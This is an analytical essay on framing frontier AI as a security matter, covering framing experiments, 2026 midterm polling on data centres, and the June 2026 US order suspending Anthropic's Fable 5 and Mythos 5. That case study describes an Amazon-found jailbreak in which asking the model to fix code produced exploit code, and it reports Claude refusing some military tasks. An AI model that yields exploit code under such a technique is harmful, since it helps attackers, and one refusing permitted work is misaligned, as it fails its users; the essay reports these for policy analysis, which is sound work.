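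| China | Political disorder, hacking, leaks, foreign restrictions, loss of control | Cyberspace Administration; state security ministry for threats to the state | Binding rules on content; voluntary framework | Reported travel warnings to AI researchers |
| Australia | Cyberattacks, in the joint Five Eyes warning | AI safety institute | Mainly existing laws | None known |
| South Korea | Harm from AI decisions in ten areas | Science ministry | AI Basic Act | None known |
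| United States | Hacking, losing the lead to China | NSA, Commerce Department, intelligence director | Executive orders, export controls | Secret benchmark, June 2026 access restrictions |

The Chinese travel warnings come from an early 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets. China is the hardest country to classify in the last column because ordinary politics differs too much between these countries for a single standard. Official checks on a chatbot before its release would be exceptional in many democracies but are routine in China, where the government already controls publishing.

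Translation causes a similar problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute would be hard to express in Chinese, and the number of times "security" appears in translated documents would reflect the translators' choices more than Chinese policy.

Six governments are also too few to separate the possible causes. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, the strongest reasons to fear each other, and large security agencies. Any of these could explain why both present AI as a contest between nations. The EU has fewer leading developers and no authority over national security, and either could explain its moderate language.

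The governments also influence one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese policy entrepreneurs created their country's AI safety body after the Bletchley summit and the founding of the British and American institutes, and designed it partly to join international discussions of frontier AI. Governments that create similar bodies may be copying each other rather than independently reaching the same conclusion about the danger.

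Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because most of a country's institutions stay the same. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the change followed a change of government in Washington more closely than it followed any published test result. A researcher could also compare what each government did in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, when all of them had to respond to the same event. Neither comparison would show which government had judged the danger correctly.

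## Surveys and experiments: whether a security framing persuades

Researchers run framing experiments to learn whether people respond to the language of security. They randomly assign each participant to read one of several short texts or to join a control group, which usually reads nothing. One text might present an issue as a threat to the nation and another as a matter of health or jobs. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the text.

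Experiments allow a comparison that historical cases do not, but participants usually answer minutes after reading a single message. In politics, people hear competing messages for months from speakers they already trust or distrust.

### Arms-race messages in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on AI in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Their report, published by GovAI (2019), a research centre then at the University of Oxford, describes a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. All of them read that an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one further text:

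- The nationalism text called for much more investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text warned that the race could cause catastrophic accidents and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning about accidents but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

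Participants then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some American advantages. These are the shares who agreed strongly or somewhat:

| Text | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
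| No further text | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect, which was to reduce agreement with the statement about military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall in agreement, but the table shows a drop of only three percentage points. The 27% figure appears to be the relative fall in the average score, which was about 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

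Even that effect could be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared each of three texts with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant. The common-humanity text also contained the same warning about accidents, but it did not lower support for military AI.

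The nationalism text did not increase support for military AI either, but with about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise of four or five points. The control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of adding to a security frame, not of introducing one. In a Brookings Institution survey the same year, 30% of respondents wanted the United States to develop AI for warfare, and 45% did if its adversaries were already doing so. That gap suggests that mentioning a rival matters, although respondents were reacting to a different situation as well as to different wording.

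People who favoured cooperation with China were about as likely as others to favour more military AI. Many respondents apparently accepted both of Nathan Sears's competing narratives, one about humanity and one about the nation.

### Stories about extinction

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one theme: catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone as similar as possible.

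The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was smaller and was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. The larger third experiment found no drop. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes.

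Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide good evidence that such stories do not distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding does not show how the stories affect institutions' agendas and funding. An agency with one budget may have to choose between two dangers that a survey participant can worry about at the same time.

The headlines were also about extinction and loss of control, not national security. The published analysis covers beliefs about risk rather than support for policies, and someone can start to find a catastrophe more plausible without wanting secrecy or emergency powers.

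Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how extinction relates to their own lives. They say that people become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that their own message tests support this. However, they aim to mobilise the public, and extinction warnings can still persuade ministers even if they do not move most people.

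A different kind of experiment suggests that a military setting need not make people nationalistic. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a seven-country study in which people chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. They preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. Sears expected rivalry to push leaders away from international rules, but leaders, unlike survey participants, have to live with the consequences of trusting a rival.

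None of these experiments compared a text presenting today's frontier AI as a national security threat with one presenting it as, for example, a jobs or health issue. Researchers have made that comparison for climate change.

### A security frame for climate change

Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Americans in December 2010 and published the results in 2012. Each participant read one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. All three articles also described the benefits of acting. The researchers had already sorted participants into six groups by their views on climate change, from alarmed to dismissive.

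The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article may have backfired among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, because it tended to make them angry. The retired American officers of 2007 had seemed best placed to reach these people.

Myers and colleagues measured emotions, which are only indirectly related to support for a law or a budget. Climate change was also already a partisan issue in 2010. Americans' opinions on AI divide much less clearly by party, so a security message about AI might not provoke the same anger. The study is still a reason not to assume that security language makes any cause more persuasive.

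### What 56% of voters said

In an NBC News exit poll for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 23% of voters said that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Commentators have since quoted the combined 56%.

Accounts differ on what voters were judging. Crowell & Moring describes the subject as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. The difference matters because a person can object to a data center near home without having an opinion on frontier models. American networks have long shared exit-poll data, so the CBS figure is probably the same result rather than independent confirmation.

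Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, CBS News (2026) reports. When voters had to pick a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The same two issues topped the Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

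The exit poll therefore shows that data centres mattered to many voters, but not that they decided the election. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI policy. If so, the mandate is much clearer on where companies may build data centres than on how they should test their models.

### What voters objected to

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. A September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% of Americans opposed having data centres built in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. The survey's authors describe it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

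The authors also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The listed reasons do not include national security. Distrust of AI, which 13% cited, comes closest, since one of those people wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

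Politicians mostly appealed to the same worries. According to MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2026), campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million by early September on advertisements that mentioned data centres. Both parties attacked tax breaks and rising electricity bills. After the vote, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for fears of losing jobs and higher energy prices. His organisation's name suggests he had reason to mention security if he thought it explained the result. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs.

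Voters complained mainly about bills, their surroundings and work. But people explaining why they oppose a data centre have little reason to mention bioweapons or China, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that they would reject a security argument. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, which could reflect any of these fears.

Asking about each danger separately also doesn't show whether a security framing persuades people. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, majorities said it was very important to manage data privacy (64%), AI cyberattacks (62%), a US–China arms race (56%) and job losses (54%). Because respondents could rate every danger very important, their answers don't show what they would give up to deal with any of them.

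### Support for slowing AI down

Polls that describe a trade-off are more informative. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, cites two results in a post-election commentary. In one, 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. In the other, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development.

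Wiblin does not name the pollsters. The second result matches a 2025 Gallup survey for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Gallup asked about safety and data security together, so some people who agreed may have been thinking of their personal information. The question also mentioned slower development in general, but not that China might take the lead, which is the drawback Trump's officials stress most. Support might be lower if a question mentioned it.

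Even so, the majorities are large enough that slightly different wording probably would not reverse them. If public opinion had decided the policy, the Trump administration's orders would probably have put more weight on caution and less on speed.

### The few people who decided

The order and the access restrictions of June 2026 came five months before the election and had nothing to do with jobs or electricity bills. The president's view decided the order, and David Sacks's telephone call seems to have swayed him. An experiment on 1,000 people measures their average reaction, so it can't show how a president will react to one adviser.

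Public samples may be less misleading about officials in general than this suggests. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 paired comparisons from earlier studies that had run the same experiments on political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups respond. But the elites in such studies seldom include people who are reading classified test results at the time.

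Specialists can still start from very different beliefs than the public. Allan Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences and compared their answers with the public's. The researchers placed high trust in international organisations. According to GovAI, only 28% of respondents in the 2018 public survey had at least a fair amount of confidence in such organisations to manage AI. A proposal for international control could therefore appeal to a government's expert advisers but not to its voters.

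Most surveys of officials cover those below the national level. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about it. Local officials run police departments and schools, so their worries naturally differ from the NSA's.

In an experiment with a think tank, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. They found that the stories attracted about as much interest as the expert information, and published the results in 2023. This fits the history of bioterrorism, in which a novel reached a president alongside the briefings. But the Schiffs measured interest by whether offices followed links or signed up for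 a webinar, which is a much smaller commitment for a legislator than voting for a new power over AI companies.

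## Effects of security status: emergency powers, secrecy and safety standards

The Trump administration took two of the most capable AI models off the market without needing a vote in Congress. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing software flaws. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them, including Americans.

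### The alleged flaw

The order followed about a day of hurried exchanges. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, and chief executive Andy Jassy passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

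Officials gave several reasons, and each would have justified a different measure. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That doesn't explain why he cut off Britons and Canadians. The official who spoke to Axios blamed the jailbreak, but American criminals could have used it too, and the order did not cover them. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks, which would have justified a time-limited pause for everyone.

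Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. As Anthropic understood it, Amazon's technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. At the end of June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

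If those tests were sound, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese spies did not deny them anything this jailbreak offered. The better argument for the order is that one gap in the safeguards could have led to others that exposed the abilities of Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July, Rasser still considered it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

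### What counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This time it relied partly on a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

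Whether the law covers access to a model is doubtful. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the problem:

1. Giving a foreigner inside the United States controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country.
2. The foreigner must actually receive the technology. In 2016 the department said that theoretical or potential access was not enough.
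3. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and using Fable 5 is much like using a cloud service.

The government would probably answer that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training its own model on the replies. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

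Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But he also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

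### Eighteen days

The shutdown hurt people the government had no reason to fear. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says it "stunted" allied countries' cyber capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it risked barring some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

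On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to withdraw the order and who would decide. A company under such an order would need most of these answers on the first day.

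During Anthropic's negotiations, co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei took a "hands-off role", Fortune (2026) reports. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the controls, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

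In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about any malicious activity and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to screen requests. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

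### An exceptional measure without a speech

The June order qualifies as an exceptional measure, although export licences are routine for advanced chips. Lutnick applied an untried power to an online service available to hundreds of millions of people, and the order covered citizens of every other country. The secrecy was less unusual, because "is informed" letters are normally confidential.

The order is a poor fit for the standard sequence of securitisation. Lutnick made no public case beforehand and did not need to persuade an audience, because Congress had already delegated the power. Thierry Balzacq's emphasis on existing laws, tools and institutions explains the episode better than an account centred on speeches. Legislators and security experts acted as an audience only after the models had gone offline.

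### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had taken its own measures against Anthropic in March because it feared that the company's models would do too little for the military. Lutnick instead feared that the models would give the wrong people too much help.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

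Hegseth made his formal finding on 3 March. He declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, said that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and cited an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with different results:

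| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

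The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic, though the ruling does not bar its products from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now use the supply chain risk designation against any contractor that honestly enforced terms the officials disliked. National Law Review adds that a software company might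 qualify for the designation simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

### Danger or punishment

The Pentagon had reason to worry. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will refuse a task. Claude had reportedly refused some tasks, and the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery.

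Trump and Hegseth also announced the removal four days before Hegseth formally found that no milder measure would be enough. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The appeals court answered that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during years of the company's AI safety advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed.

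Ending the contract would have dealt with much of the danger of an unreliable supplier. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break", and barring contractors also keeps Claude out of products the Pentagon buys from others. But given the timing and Lin's findings, punishment was probably part of the motive. The designation also arose from a customer's dispute over terms of use, so it is weak evidence that officials were concerned about misuse, loss of control or rival states.

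The evidence that the June order was a punishment is weaker. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and officials asked for a pause before they issued an order. DW reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The earlier dispute may have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic without making them want to punish it.

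### Few decision-makers, unseen criteria

The British think tank RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a small group decides who may use the models, on terms nobody else can see. The June events support this objection. One company's report led one cabinet member to write a letter, and Anthropic says it received the evidence only orally. The classified hacking benchmark in Trump's June executive order raises the same problem.

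Some secrecy is justified. Attackers would use a working jailbreak if officials published it, and developers could train their models to pass a benchmark if its questions were public. Neither reason justifies secrecy about who decides, how long an order lasts or how a company can appeal. The public learned the terms of Lutnick's order within days only because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained the letter.

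### Other countries look elsewhere

RUSI expects the push for national AI models to spread beyond the European Union. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other governments might turn to open Chinese models, which they can run on their own computers without American permission. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

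But many of these projects predate the June order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026. Governments also have other reasons to want their own models, such as language and local industry. The order gave them a new argument, but showing that it changed their plans would require budgets or contracts from before and after it.

An American official could reply that export controls are meant to exclude foreigners, which would be a good defense if they kept dangerous abilities from adversaries. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it better at home. If they are right, the controls temporarily cut off allies without preventing adversaries from catching up.

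### Dependence on official favour

Without agreed standards, each company has to bargain alone with the government. RUSI calls the danger "capture", meaning that governments could shape what the companies sell. The more common complaint is that companies shape the rules. Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position in June because its best product was offline, it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and the Pentagon was trying to remove it from military work.

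Anthropic ended the month by promising the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power. Because it made these promises during a shutdown, they are poor evidence of what it would have agreed to freely. It may still have made them out of conviction, since it had worked with government testers for almost two years and says that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a fair legal process.

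RUSI notes that official "trusted partner" status may help a company win customers and keep competitors out. But a developer can survive official hostility. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts, and its valuation still passed $900 billion. A start-up with one large government customer would find such a dispute much harder to survive.

### Attention to basic defences

RUSI worries that officials and companies who concentrate on the newest models will neglect secure logins, phishing and weaknesses in the software they buy. Most intruders don't need a frontier model if they can get a password from an employee. RUSI also thinks the focus on American companies' closed models obscures how much an attacker can do with an open model, good tools and skill.

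This is plausible, but RUSI gives no figures showing that spending or staff moved away from basic work. The Five Eyes agencies did the reverse in June, when they used alarm about AI to repeat old advice about repairing software. The best evidence of harm to defenders is that they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for over two weeks, and that the new classifier sometimes interrupts programmers who are only debugging their own code.

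### Khlaaf and Myers West on safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that treating AI as a security matter makes AI systems less safe. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power.

Starr argued that engineers can estimate how likely a system is to kill people, but society has to decide how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that the system stays below that threshold. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in daily life.

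No democratic process has set such a threshold for frontier AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead. If losing a race to China would be a catastrophe, almost any harm from an unreliable system can seem acceptable by comparison. They also criticise AI developers for using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" to describe much weaker checks, and call this "safety revisionism". The military may then adopt systems that would fail its ordinary engineering standards, and adversaries could exploit the systems' weaknesses.

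Khlaaf and Myers West's historical comparison is strong. American engineers developed strict methods for nuclear safety during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not have to lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about motives, because they group safety advocates who want to slow AI down with companies and officials who want to adopt it faster. Starr's method also works best when engineers can estimate how often parts fail, and nobody has such figures for rare disasters caused by AI. They could reply that AI should not be used in weapons if nobody can estimate how often it will fail.

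In 2026 security status led officials to seek stricter safety standards in one case and looser ones in another. Lutnick stopped a commercial model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions and punished it for refusing. The Pentagon's demand fits what Khlaaf and Myers West predicted for military use, while the June order shows that officials can become stricter when they consider who else might use a model.

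### The gains

Speed is the clearest advantage. A normal federal rule requires public notice and a comment period, which usually takes months, while Lutnick acted about a day after Amazon's finding reached the government. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. If that jailbreak let criminals attack power grids, a process lasting months would be useless. But officials can also do harm by acting this quickly, and they took 18 days to reverse this decision completely.

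Security agencies can also tell companies things outsiders don't know. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and company staff with security clearances would share classified information. The government might know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and what they lack, while a developer can see what its users ask. Either could miss a threat that would be obvious to someone with both kinds of information.

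Hersman thinks the need is greatest in biology. Companies and agencies already have channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, but she says none exist for biological risks. She cites a study in which a model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that the study measured only knowledge. A centre like this would give intelligence agencies reports on what people type into commercial products, so the civil liberties protections she calls for would have to be strong.

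Officials also gain technical help. Staff from the civilian testing body CAISI tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic has promised to assign engineers to work alongside government testers. Classifying the work can limit this help, because foreign nationals generally can't get an American security clearance and, as Rozenshtein stresses, the leading developers depend heavily on foreign researchers.

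The last gain is political support, since security language can win over people who reject ordinary regulation, though perhaps only for dangers they already regard as security matters, such as foreign hackers. In May, Sacks telephoned Trump partly because he feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory licensing. In June, he defended an order that made Anthropic apply for a licence. He presented it as a last resort against a company that would not fix a dangerous flaw, so he may have seen no contradiction. Still, it is hard to imagine him accepting the same requirement as consumer protection.

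### Between inaction and shutdown

Several proposals would give officials something to do between ignoring a flaw and shutting down a model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria, which can be applied to Amazon's finding using Anthropic's description of it:

| Criterion | Scores high if | Amazon's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
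| Capability gain | It helps even experts much more than existing tools do | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works after one or two attempts | Unclear, though the request seems simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | Unclear |

By this scale, a new classifier would have been a better response than a shutdown. But Anthropic proposed the scale after its dispute with the government, and the ratings in the last column depend on the company's own account. The June draft also has no rule for combining the four scores, though a technique that is easy and widely known but adds little ability might be less urgent than a difficult one that lets an expert attack a bank.

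Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have a range of emergency remedies. It would treat all developers alike, include safeguards against capture and work towards having allies recognise its reviews. He responds to the objection that companies would capture such an agency by saying that one company's unchecked claim had just determined what happened to another's product. His response shows that the existing arrangement is vulnerable, but not that a new agency would be less vulnerable.

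The government used milder measures in June, but mostly in the wrong order. After its request for a pause failed, it went straight to a worldwide restriction, then allowed selected partners access, and finally accepted a better classifier. An agency with a published procedure might have first given Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw, then limited access to vetted users, and suspended access only if the company could not or would not fix the flaw.

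RUSI borrows other limits from information security, saying officials should get only the access they need, for a limited time and in proportion to the risk. It asks whether the 30 days of early access in Trump's executive order are the minimum a review needs or just what officials could negotiate. The second is more likely, since the draft had allowed 90 days before Sacks objected. RUSI admits that standards bodies work slowly and suggests agreeing first on basic disclosure and on published criteria for triggering a review.

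Special powers could also be given an expiry date. If Lutnick's order had been set to lapse after ten days unless he renewed it with written reasons, he would have had to justify it by 22 June or let it end. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a real review. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. Requiring a court or Congress to approve each renewal would make routine renewal harder, though judges or legislators would have to see the classified evidence.

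### What the June episode can show

The order shows that the US government can remove a frontier model from worldwide use within hours, and that at least one developer will comply before a court rules. But one order is not enough evidence to tell how often officials would do this, or whether they would treat a company they liked the same way.

It also cannot show that the order prevented an attack. One would expect no known attacks using Amazon's technique whether the shutdown worked or the flaw was harmless. Secret evidence of a more serious flaw could help settle the question, and the four House members offered to hear any such evidence in a classified meeting.
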